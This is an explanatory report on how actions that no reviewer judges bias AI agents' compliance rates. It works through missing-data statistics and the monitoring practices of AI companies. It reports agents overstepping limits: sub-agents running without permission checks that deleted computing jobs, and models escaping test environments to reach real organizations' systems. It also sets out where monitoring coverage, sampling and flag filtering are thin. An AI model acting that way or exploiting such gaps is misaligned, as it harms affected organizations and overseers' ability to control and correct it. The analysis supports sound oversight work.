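# Unreviewed AI Agent Actions and Biased Compliance Rates

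## What a compliance rate counts and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running a command, editing a file, querying a database or sending a message. Companies that deploy agents, and auditors who check them, often summarise the agents' behaviour with a compliance rate, the share of actions that followed a stated set of rules. The rules may come from a law, a security standard or the company's own policy. The rate is an average of verdicts, which are recorded judgements of whether an action complied. Some actions never receive a verdict, and if they break the rules more often than the actions that do, a rate that leaves them out overstates the agent's compliance.

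Statisticians have studied this problem, which they call missing data, for half a century, often in surveys and clinical trials, where people skip questions or drop out. Most of their findings also apply to AI agents.

### From action to statistic

Producing a published compliance rate takes four steps. The agent acts, software logs the action, a reviewer gives a verdict, and an analyst averages the verdicts. The reviewer can be a person, a monitor or a judge. A monitor is an AI model or rule-based program that reads agents' actions in deployment and flags suspicious ones. A judge is an AI model that grades an agent's output or action record, usually in a test.

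All four steps are easy to see in MAC-Bench, a test of whether agents keep to legal and security rules under pressure. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, built simulated workplaces in which a central logger records every tool call, database query and file operation. An auditor, either a set of fixed checks or a language model, goes through the record and marks each applicable rule as broken (1) or kept (0). The marks, weighted by severity, give each run a violation score between 0 and 1, and the compliance rate over N runs is

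compliance rate = 1 − (1/N) × (sum of the N violation scores).

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more basic version, a violation rate that is the simple average of one value per case. Both formulas need a value for each of the N items, so an analyst who has items without a verdict must either fill in values or reduce N.

Reading an agent's actions is worthwhile because the results may not show what it did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study by Levy and colleagues of web agents that worked under a written policy. Nearly 40% of the tasks the agents completed successfully involved a policy violation.

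A review can fail to settle whether an action complied. The runtime monitor described in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) checks each safety property after each event, and its possible verdicts include "violated" and "inconclusive". When a result is inconclusive, the monitor adds one to a counter and continues. Anyone who later computes a compliance rate must count these results as compliant, count them as violations, or drop them, and each choice gives a different rate.

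A compliance rate also depends on which log it is computed from. The monitor in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) keeps one log of only the events it accepted and an audit record of every event it observed, including those it blocked or redacted, each with its verdict. A rate computed from the log of accepted events leaves out every attempted violation that the monitor stopped, so it is suitable for measuring harm done but not how the agent behaves.

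A compliance rate also depends on the unit counted, so two honest analysts can publish different rates for the same agents if one counts actions and the other counts tasks. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 sampled tool calls, with "not inferable" among the permitted answers. Because Anthropic sampled single calls, a coding job with hundreds of file edits weighs far more in the averages than an errand that took three calls.

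### An example with 10,000 actions

At a hypothetical company, agents perform 10,000 actions in a month. Reviewers give a verdict on 9,000 of them and find 90 violations. The other 1,000 are unreviewed, meaning they have no usable verdict, whatever the reason. The reviewed-only compliance rate, computed from the actions with a verdict, is 8,910 out of 9,000, or 99.0%.

The rate over all 10,000 actions depends on how the unreviewed thousand behaved:

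| Violation rate among the 1,000 unreviewed actions | Violations nobody saw | Violations in all 10,000 actions | Compliance rate over all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 190 | 98.1% |
| 30% | 300 | 390 | 96.1% |

The general rule is short. Write c for coverage, the share of all actions that received a verdict (here 0.9), and write v and u for the violation rates among reviewed and unreviewed actions. The violation rate over all actions is c × v + (1 − c) × u, and the reviewed-only figure falls short of it by

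(1 − c) × (u − v).

The error is thus the share of actions that went unreviewed multiplied by the difference in violation rate between unreviewed and reviewed actions. In the last row of the table it is 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.01), or 2.9 percentage points. That is small relative to the 99% compliance rate but large relative to the number of violations. The reviewed-only rate implies about 100 violations when there were 390, and the reviewers saw fewer than one in four of those. If the analyst assumes nothing about u, it can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and these two extremes give the worst-case bounds on the compliance rate.

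The MAC-Bench results suggest that an agent's compliance can vary enough with circumstances for one group of actions to have a 30% violation rate while the rest have a 1% rate. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a compliance rate of 99.1% on neutral requests and 40.2% when the request claimed a senior executive's authority. They designed those scenarios to provoke violations, and their rate weights rules by severity, so neither number transfers to an ordinary workplace. Still, an agent can comply almost perfectly in one kind of situation and poorly in another, and it then matters a good deal which kind the reviewers missed.

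### Three ways for verdicts to go missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians trace the division of missing data into three mechanisms to that paper, and each mechanism has a counterpart in the oversight of agents.

Verdicts are *missing completely at random* when every action has the same chance of lacking one. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. An equivalent in oversight is a server fault that makes the monitor's machine drop one action in ten at random. The 1,000 lost actions are then a random sample of the 10,000, so about 1% of them are violations, the same as among the reviewed actions, and the reviewed-only compliance rate of 99.0% is accurate apart from chance error.

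Verdicts are *missing at random* when, among actions with the same recorded features, whether an action has a verdict is unrelated to whether it is a violation. Despite the name, review rates can differ widely between groups of actions, as long as the log records the feature behind the difference. Suppose the invented company reviews shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) less often than file edits. Its agents made 8,000 file edits, all with a verdict, including 40 violations. They also ran 2,000 shell commands, and reviewers judged a random half of these and found 50 violations, a rate of 5%. The totals are still 9,000 verdicts and 90 violations, so the reviewed-only compliance rate is still 99.0%. But all the unreviewed actions are shell commands, and at 5% they include about 50 more violations, which makes the rate over all actions about 98.6%. An analyst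 who knows which tool each action used can correct the reviewed-only figure.

In practice, the share of actions reviewed often depends on a recorded feature of those actions, and the resulting error can understate compliance as well as overstate it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that its classifier needs to review only a small share of its agents' actions, because allowlists (lists of commands approved in advance) or sandboxing (running commands in isolation) already cover many of the others. If the skipped commands are safer than the reviewed ones, a rate computed from the classifier's verdicts alone would make the agents look worse than they are.

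Verdicts are *missing not at random* when, even among actions with the same recorded features, whether an action has a verdict is related to whether it is a violation. This can happen when a reviewer leaves ambiguous actions blank. For example, an agent has deleted a folder, and the reviewer cannot tell whether the user had agreed to it. If ambiguous actions are violations more often than clear ones, and the log has no field for ambiguity, the blank entries contain more violations than an analyst would expect from the recorded features. The 30% row of the table is an example.

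Let R be 1 if an action has a verdict, Y be 1 if it is a violation, and X stand for its recorded features. Under missing completely at random, P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). Under missing at random, P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Under missing not at random, the probability still depends on Y once X is known. A reviewed-only rate is a complete-case analysis, which *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) describes as generally justified only when data are missing completely at random. Of the three oversight examples, only the server fault meets that condition.

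Whether verdicts are missing at random can depend on what the log records, even when reviewers behave the same way. Anthropic estimated that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement is broader than a verdict, but suppose verdicts are also less common on complex tasks, and those tasks produce more violations. Verdicts may then be missing at random for a company that records task complexity, but they are missing not at random for a company that has the same agents and reviewers and doesn't record it.

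Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, express missingness at random as a condition on causes. For a log in which only the verdict can be missing, the condition is that, once the recorded features are held fixed, no causal route connects whether an action is a violation to whether its verdict is missing. A direct effect breaks this condition, as when an agent conceals an action because it is a violation. So does an unrecorded common cause, such as ambiguity.

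Recording and adjusting for more features does not always help, and on this point Mathur and colleagues depart from standard advice. Suppose long sessions have two causes, hard tasks and a busy server. Hard tasks also lead to violations, and a busy server also leads to lost verdicts. If task difficulty and server load are unrelated, verdicts go missing independently of violations. Among sessions of equal length, however, the two causes are linked, because a long session on a quiet server probably involved a hard task. Adjusting for session length alone therefore creates a bias that was not there before. In a Swedish health survey, the researchers concluded that income was a variable of this type and that including it pulled the estimated effects toward zero.

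### One log, two explanations

An analyst cannot tell from the log whether verdicts are missing at random. The shell command log, for example, has 950 commands marked compliant, 50 marked as violations and 1,000 with no verdict, so it doesn't show how many of those 1,000 were violations.

One explanation is that commands without a verdict have the same 5% violation rate as commands with one. The commands would then include 100 violations and 1,900 compliant commands, and the reviewers would have judged half of each group. Verdicts would be missing at random, and compliance over all 10,000 actions would be 98.6%.

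Another explanation is that 30% of the commands without verdicts are violations. There would then be 350 violations, of which the reviewers judged 14%, and 1,650 compliant commands, of which they judged 58%. Verdicts would be missing not at random, and overall compliance would be 96.1%. The log is identical under both explanations. A longer log would not distinguish them, because ten million actions in the same proportions would fit both equally well.

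Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that this holds in general. They start with any model in which data are missing not at random, fitted to the observed data. They keep everything the model implies about the observed values and replace only its predictions for the missing values, given the observed ones, with predictions that do not depend on which values went missing. The resulting missing-at-random model fits the observed data exactly as well. Statisticians can test one assumption against the other, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if the particular not-at-random model it uses is true, which the observed data cannot establish. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that this check would require the missing data.

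Evidence that verdicts are missing at random has to come from outside the recorded verdicts. A server's error history might show that its failures were unrelated to content, and reviewers' notes might show why they gave up. Judging a random sample of the actions that have no verdict is better still. An auditor who has none of this evidence and treats verdicts as missing at random is making an assumption. It may be reasonable, but the size of the sample is no evidence for it.

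### Coverage and accuracy

Companies often defend a compliance rate by citing the monitor's accuracy, which is the share of its verdicts that are correct. Accuracy doesn't measure coverage, the share of actions that have a verdict at all. Suppose all 9,000 verdicts in the invented company are correct, so the monitor is 100% accurate. With 300 violations among the actions without a verdict, the reported 99.0% is still 2.9 points too high, and a better monitor that reads the same 9,000 actions would not correct the error.

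Reviewing every action doesn't guarantee an accurate compliance rate either. If a monitor reviews all 10,000 actions, misses half of the 390 violations and raises no false alarms, it finds 195 violations. The company then reports about 98% compliance when the true rate is 96.1%.

"Coverage" also has other meanings. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines a coverage score as the share of artifact classes, the kinds of item being checked, that have at least one enforcement, monitoring or audit path. A system can score 100% even if a tenth of its individual actions receive no verdict. The paper warns that a high score does not prove security, since only testing shows whether a control fires.

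*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies classifiers that may decline to answer. It distinguishes a classifier's average score on the cases it answered, the share of cases it answered, and the score it would have had if it had answered every case. A classifier that abstains where it is weak scores better on the answered cases than it would on all of them. Estimating the score on all cases requires, among other conditions, that every type of input have some chance of an answer. Similarly, estimating an agent's compliance rate across all its actions requires that every type of action have some chance of a verdict. If reviewers always give up on commands they cannot decode, the log contains no verdicts on such commands, and their violation rate could be anything.

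## How actions go unreviewed in company monitoring

An action has to pass through several stages before a person judges it, and it can drop out at any of them. Software may never log it. The company's monitors may not cover that kind of work, or they may read only a sample that doesn't include the action. If a monitor flags it, a later filter may discard the flag, or people may not have time to read it. These losses don't all bias a compliance rate in the same direction, and some are much easier to correct for than others.

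Anthropic has described its monitoring system in enough detail to follow an action through it. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concerned a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning AI models read the records after an agent has acted. An offline monitor can't prevent a violation, but it can alert people to one in time to undo the damage.

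### Actions missing from the log

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, retells a case from the company's report. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring did not cover those either. One sub-agent deleted a large number of the cluster's computing jobs, and staff learned about the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record with which to check.

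Unlogged actions are left out of the denominator, so reported coverage is too high. If agents at the hypothetical company with 10,000 logged actions and 9,000 verdicts took another 500 actions that no log recorded, the company would still report 90% coverage, but the true figure would be 9,000 out of 10,500, or 85.7%. Its worst-case bounds would also be too narrow, because the analyst would compute them for 1,000 unreviewed actions instead of 1,500.

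Unlogged actions probably break the rules more often than logged ones, so leaving them out makes agents look more compliant than they are. An improvised or outdated setup can lack both logging and permission checks, in which case it leads to both violations and missing verdicts, and is itself unrecorded. A single faulty setting can have the same effect. Because of one, Anthropic lost both a set of safety classifiers and the log of their flags on contractors' traffic for eleven months.

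One case isn't enough to estimate how large the difference is, and the job deletion was noticed because it did visible damage. Nobody would have noticed unlogged agents that did their work properly or unlogged violations that broke nothing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters at the time of the August report.

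### Work outside the monitored population

A company can log an action without ever showing it to a monitor. In April, Anthropic's offline monitors covered most internal users, but not reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks for reward) or most evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do). Anthropic had a separate monitoring system for training. It also logged all reinforcement learning and most evaluations so that staff could search the records later.

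After OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. It published the results on July 30 as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each incident, a Claude model had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its work on containing and monitoring internal agents had a gap: "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts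 afterwards.

A compliance rate that left these evaluations out would probably have been too high. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity tests reward a model for persistence and for finding ways round obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times on models with reduced safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one such challenge 122 times in late July with several companies' models. According to ai.rud.is, agents acted against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs, or 8%. The institute wrote up this challenge because it had gone wrong, so the rate across all such tests is presumably much lower.

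Even so, the omission might hardly change a simple compliance rate. Anthropic found its three incidents in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. If each incident counts as one transcript, 99.998% of the transcripts contained no such incident. Serious violations can be so rare that they barely affect the percentage, whether or not reviewers look in the right place.

Anthropic's scan also started from an incomplete list. The 141,000 transcripts were those in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter which period, models and types of evaluation the scan covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search for relevant transcripts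 had missed a set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four had occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, which made up a very small part of the agents' work.

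ai.rud.is places the summer's cybersecurity incidents at a different point in the system. The blog states that all the incidents behind the August report's higher risk rating fell in traffic that Anthropic sampled at a rate of 0.2%. Anthropic's own statements fit poorly with this. The 0.2% rate applies to a category of internal traffic, whereas the UK institute ran its own tests and the July 30 incidents took place in a partner's environment. Anthropic also describes evaluations as something its monitoring work missed. The difference matters for estimation. A random 0.2% sample gives a thin but unbiased picture of the traffic it comes from, while traffic outside the monitored population gives no picture at all.

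In April, Anthropic argued that its gaps in coverage were less worrying than they might seem. When staff asked Mythos Preview to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, the model did not name the real ones. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to exploit them, and compared the gaps to "a fixed reduction in classifier recall", where recall is the share of violations that a monitor catches. This is a reasonable argument against bias caused by agents choosing unmonitored places to break rules. But it doesn't rule out bias from conditions that both encourage violations and leave them unmonitored. In the July 30 incidents, people had put the models in evaluations that did both. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

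### Actions that the sample misses

Anthropic's monitors read some of the monitored traffic in full and small samples of the rest. One monitor reads only the agent's response, including any written reasoning. Another also reads the prompt, which contains the instructions and the earlier conversation. The April rates below come from Anthropic's update, and the August rates come from the summary by ai.rud.is. A scaffold is the program that runs a model as an agent and carries out its tool calls.

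| Traffic | What the monitor reads | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning, from the most common scaffolds | Response only | All | All |
| Other responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% | 5% |
| Exchanges from the most common scaffolds in which the agent calls a tool to act | Prompt and response | 25% | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% | 0.2% |
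| Remaining traffic (in April, a sample of all traffic) | Prompt and response | 0.02% | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The word "all" in the top row needs qualifying, because a monitor that reads only the response may not be able to tell whether the user had authorized a deletion or forbidden it. Anthropic partly addresses this by sending everything the response-only monitor flags to the fuller monitor, but a response that looks innocent without its prompt may not be flagged.

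Random sampling within one row of the table doesn't bias that row's violation rate, because the unreviewed actions are missing completely at random. It adds only chance error. Bias appears when an analyst pools the rows. Suppose the common scaffolds and the other tool-using traffic each produce 100,000 exchanges, with violation rates of 0.5% and 3%. At sampling rates of 25% and 0.2%, the fuller monitor reads 25,000 exchanges from the first group and 200 from the second. If it makes no mistakes, it finds about 125 violations in the first group and 6 in the second. The pooled violation rate is then 131 out of 25,200, or 0.52%, while the true rate across both groups is 1.75%.

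If the two violation rates were swapped, the pooled figure would be about 3% and the agents would look worse than they are. The bias could plausibly run in either direction at a real company. Anthropic heavily samples exchanges in which an agent acts, and these offer more chances to break a rule. But the lightly sampled traffic may include more of the unusual setups that standard controls don't cover. Anthropic knows its sampling rates, so it can remove this bias by weighting the verdicts.

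Weighting won't help much when the sample is too small to include rare violations. If one exchange in 1,000 involves a given violation, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one. Finding no violations in lightly sampled traffic is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

A monitor is also more likely to see some part of a longer session. If Anthropic samples each eligible exchange independently at 25%, a session with two of them has a 44% chance of having at least one read, and a session with twenty has a 99.7% chance. Because a prompt usually includes the earlier conversation, one sampled exchange can show the monitor much of what came before. Anthropic says this is why its 25% sample covers most prompts from the common scaffolds. An analyst who counts only sessions with at least one sampled exchange will therefore include too large a share of long ones. If long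 sessions involve harder tasks and more violations, the agents will look less compliant than they are.

### Flags that a later filter discards

In April, the fuller monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. A second stage removed 95% of the flags by filtering out common kinds of false alarm, and a summarizing tool selected the most concerning actions for researchers. At those rates, 100,000 exchanges produce about 1,000 flags, and about 50 remain after filtering.

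Some correct flags don't reach researchers. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by accident, and the monitor flagged the exchange both times, but neither case reached researchers through the system. Anthropic thinks this is likely because the second stage focuses on routes to severe harm, though it adds that the deletions clearly violated what the user wanted. The unlogged sub-agent in the August report did much the same thing, so one monitoring system can miss the same kind of violation either by not logging it or by not passing on the flag.

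Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 flags are real violations, that the monitor missed none, and that the 50 surviving flags include 40 of them. An analyst who treats the 950 discarded flags as compliant gets a violation rate of 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%, when the true rate is 0.2%. Excluding the discarded flags as unreviewed doesn't help, since 40 in 99,050 is also 0.04%. Both methods overstate compliance because discarded flags are far more likely to be violations than traffic the monitor never flagged.

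Anthropic has little evidence on how many real violations its filter removes. Staff added five transcripts from an internal exercise, in which people had staged attacks, to a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share surfaced runs from about 28% to over 99%. Staged attacks are also closer to what the filter looks for than accidental deletions are. Anthropic did not run a similar test on flags from the response-only monitor, and it regularly updates the filters without measuring how many violations the new version removes. A change in the number of surfaced violations from one month to the next could therefore be due to the filters rather than the agents.

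### Flags that nobody reads

Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) a week. Anthropic gave that number in April, and ai.rud.is repeats it for August.

If people can read only a fixed number of trajectories and an analyst counts the unread ones as compliant, agents will appear to improve whenever the company uses them more, even if their behavior hasn't changed. Suppose the agents produce 100,000 trajectories in a week, and people read 50 of them and confirm 40 violations. The confirmed violation rate is 0.04%. If traffic doubles and the agents behave as before, people still read 50 trajectories and confirm about 40 violations, so the rate falls to 0.02%.

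A compliance rate computed only from the trajectories that people read is biased in the opposite direction. In the example it would be 20%, because the monitor and the filter selected those 50 trajectories for looking suspicious.

Anthropic has hit the same bottleneck in checking its training tasks. Its automated tools flag tasks that are faulty or that a model could pass by cheating, and a person then has to review each flag. Anthropic writes that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were arising faster than it could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed flags as false positives and left flawed tasks in use too long. A queue of flagged agent actions awaiting human decisions can overflow in the same way.

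Reading a trajectory isn't always enough to tell whether a violation occurred. When Anthropic's staff find something strange, they decide how much effort to put into investigating it, and they are less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. This is a sensible use of their time, but it leaves minor violations unconfirmed more often than serious ones, so a compliance rate based on completed investigations will include too few violations.

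### Routine actions exempt from review

Skipping actions can also make agents look worse than they are. Reviewing everything is expensive, so companies direct their checks at the actions most likely to do harm. Anthropic's 25% sample includes only exchanges in which the agent calls a tool to act. Anthropic also runs what it calls auto-mode classifiers on some of the most autonomous internal uses of agents and isolates others in sandboxes. Cursor's allowlists have a similar effect.

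Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and the company exempts 8,000 routine ones, such as opening a project file, from review. Eight of the exempt actions are violations (0.1%). The company reviews the other 2,000 actions and finds 40 violations (2%). The compliance rate is 98.0% for the reviewed actions but 99.5% for all 10,000.

The higher figure depends on the exempt actions being safer, but the review process produces no evidence about whether they are. Opening a file is usually routine, but not if the file contains someone's passwords. If 3% of the exempt actions were violations, there would be 280 violations in total and compliance would be 97.2%, so the reviewed-only figure of 98.0% would be too high.

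Exemptions can also go out of date. The sub-agents that deleted the cluster jobs ran without permission checks because of old instructions that, according to ai.rud.is, nobody had revisited. Such instructions may have made sense when agents were less capable or had access to less.

A small random sample of all traffic is a partial remedy, and Anthropic's 0.02% sample served that purpose in April. Out of a million routine exchanges, a monitor would read about 200, which is enough to notice a violation rate of 3% but not to tell 0.1% from zero. The sample only works if it is drawn from all the traffic, so it is a concern that ai.rud.is describes this part of the coverage as inconsistent in August.

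### What the denominator includes

The same monitoring system can have high or low coverage depending on which actions the company counts. In its April update, Anthropic describes its offline monitoring as covering the majority of agentic usage but only a minority of sandboxed agentic usage, which includes training and evaluations. For August, ai.rud.is reports that roughly half of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from agent scaffolds pass through the fuller monitor at some point. To work out the error in a compliance rate, an analyst would need the share of actions with a verdict, which none of these figures provides.

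OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in October 2026 that monitoring covered between 75% and 94% of a broader set of agent traffic. The two figures can both be correct because they are percentages of different totals.

The choice of coverage figure makes a large difference to a compliance rate. Suppose the violation rate is ten percentage points higher in unmonitored traffic than in monitored traffic. With 99.9% coverage, a compliance rate calculated from reviewed actions alone is off by only 0.01 points. With coverage of 94% to 75%, it is off by 0.6 to 2.5 points. A company could quote the 99.9% figure alongside a compliance rate for all its agents, and readers would conclude that unreviewed actions hardly matter.

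monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test their claims about monitoring. They treat the claim that monitors run in every internal setting where agents work as separate from the claim that the monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue.

Evaluators need a good deal of access to test the claim about coverage, and METR's reviewers did not have it for the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who have only a company's report can judge whether its account of its coverage is plausible,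 but can't search its systems for agents that the account leaves out, such as the ones on the cluster, which Anthropic itself discovered only after the jobs had gone.

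## When an AI judge abstains or fails to answer

An action that reaches a judge can still go without a verdict, because the judge may decline to decide or its answer may get lost or never arrive. Published tests of AI agents handle these cases differently. Whether a test drops them, counts them as compliant or counts them as violations can change which agent looks safest.

### Five kinds of missing verdict

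A judge *abstains* when it reads the record and picks an option such as "cannot tell". It *refuses* when its safety training or its provider's content filter stops it from handling the record, for instance because the record contains attack code. Its output is *unreadable* when the software collecting the verdicts can't extract one from its reply, perhaps because the reply hit a length limit before reaching a conclusion. A *timeout* means that no reply arrived in the time allowed. A record can also be *too incomplete to judge*, for example when it shows that an agent sent a file but not who received it.

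Suppose all five causes contributed to the hypothetical company's 1,000 unreviewed actions, and 300 of those actions are violations. The other 9,000 actions have a verdict, and 90 of them are violations. Each row below adds the actions from one cause to those 9,000, using invented counts.

| Why there is no verdict | Actions | Violations among them | Compliance if dropped | If counted as compliant | If counted as violations | True compliance |
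|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 400 | 140 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| Refusal | 100 | 70 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Unreadable output | 150 | 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| Timeout | 200 | 20 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Incomplete record | 150 | 65 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| All five together | 1,000 | 300 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 89.1% | 96.1% |

Dropping the actions without verdicts gives almost the same result as counting them as compliant, because it implicitly assigns them the violation rate of the reviewed actions, which here is only 1%. An analyst who drops them to avoid making an assumption is therefore still assuming that almost all of them are compliant.

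No single rule works for every row. Dropping is accurate for the unreadable outputs, because a formatting fault has little to do with what the agent did. For the refusals, the closest rule is to count them all as violations. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs the log to record why each verdict is missing. The cause also determines the remedy, since rerunning the judge may fix a timeout but can't supply a recipient missing from the record.

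### How published tests handle missing verdicts

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a purchasing assistant at a simulated company. A regulation favoured vendors with an environmental certificate, but those vendors charged nearly twice as much as the others. The agent complied if it recommended a certified vendor. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each reply and extracted the vendor's name.

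The study drops trials that yielded no vendor. The share dropped ranges from 0.2% for Gemma 4 31B to 12.7% for Nemotron 3 Super. Okamoto and colleagues call the resulting rates upper bounds on compliance, reasoning that an agent that names no vendor has not complied either.

That is correct if compliance means choosing a certified vendor. But an agent that recommends nothing hasn't broken a purchasing rule, so these trials show neither compliance nor a violation. Nemotron complied in 72.6% of the trials that yielded a vendor, which implies a violation rate of 27.4%. If 12.7% of all its trials yielded none, then about 63.4% of all trials were compliant, 23.9% were violations and 12.7% were neither. Leaving out the trials without a vendor makes both the compliance rate and the violation rate too high.

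The upper bound could also fail. The paper describes the dropped trials both as ones where the agent named no specific vendor and as ones where the extracting model could not resolve a recommendation. The second description could include a muddled reply that did favour a certified vendor. Okamoto and colleagues had two more models repeat the extraction on a sample of 500 replies, and their answers matched the recorded vendor 97.9% and 99.4% of the time. Those percentages cover only replies where the original extraction had found a vendor, so they don't show how often it missed a recommendation in the dropped trials.

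Nemotron's rank depends on how the missing trials are counted. It ranks fourth of the twelve models on the published rates. It falls to seventh if every dropped trial counts as non-compliant and rises to third, with 76.1%, if they all count as compliant. These estimates assume that each model's share of dropped trials also applies to the trials behind its compliance rate, although the paper counts somewhat different sets. Losses also vary between conditions within a model. Some conditions kept only 15 of their 25 trials, so a condition with a published rate of 100% could have a rate as low as 60% if the missing ten did not comply.

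*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) keeps unresolved cases visible by giving them their own category. The paper tests thirteen models in more than 2,500 long interactions with simulated users, many of whom tried to manipulate the agent. Each run is labelled a safe completion, a correct refusal, an unsafe completion, an over-refusal or "indeterminate". A run is indeterminate if a tool failure or other technical fault kept it from reaching a conclusion. Cases in which the judge has low confidence go to a person instead.

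Between 2% and 5% of runs were indeterminate, depending on the model, and these runs matter more for models with low unsafe rates. GPT-5.6 Sol had 2% unsafe completions and 2% indeterminate runs, so its unsafe rate would roughly double if all its indeterminate runs had been unsafe. Under the same assumption, Mistral Large 3's unsafe rate would rise from 58% to about 63%.

Counting interrupted runs as safe would be especially misleading in a test like this one, because violations tend to come late. In a set of 16 unsafe runs that Asif and colleagues examined turn by turn, none became unsafe in the first four turns, and it took until turn 11 for half of them to become unsafe. A run that crashes on turn five has had little opportunity to become unsafe. Likewise, a monitor that times out after reading only the start of a long session has had little opportunity to detect a violation.

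Researchers may exclude long records before any judge sees them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace the origins of errors in failed agent runs from two public collections. They left out seven records longer than 200,000 characters because they considered them too long to read in one pass. Six came from the same collection, and Wang and colleagues warn that their sample from it is skewed toward short runs.

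Wang and colleagues searched the raw text of the logs and also found failures to answer that looked like answers. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, a provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The original labellers of these runs mostly blamed another agent.

These were agents rather than judges, but software that collects verdicts can have the same fault. If it records "compliant" whenever the judge crashes, the log will show full coverage, and statistical methods for missing data won't help because no data will appear to be missing. An auditor can check for this by comparing the number of recorded verdicts with the number of replies the judge produced.

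### Whether refusals are random

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the abilities of AI models from incomplete test results. It lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and exceeded rate limits, as causes of data missing completely at random, because such failures are external. Later, it uses test questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of data missing *not* at random. Both passages concern the models being tested, but a judge's refusals raise the same question of whether its verdicts are missing at random.

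The first classification is hard to defend, because a safety refusal depends on a record's content, which is also what a compliance review assesses. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 records contain attack code. Most of these come from legitimate security testing, but 100 are violations. The other 9,500 records include 95 violations. A judge refuses 60% of the records with attack code, whether or not they are violations, and none of the others. It therefore gives 9,700 verdicts and, if they are all correct, finds 135 violations. The compliance rate among reviewed records is 98.6%, which is higher than the true rate of 98.05%.

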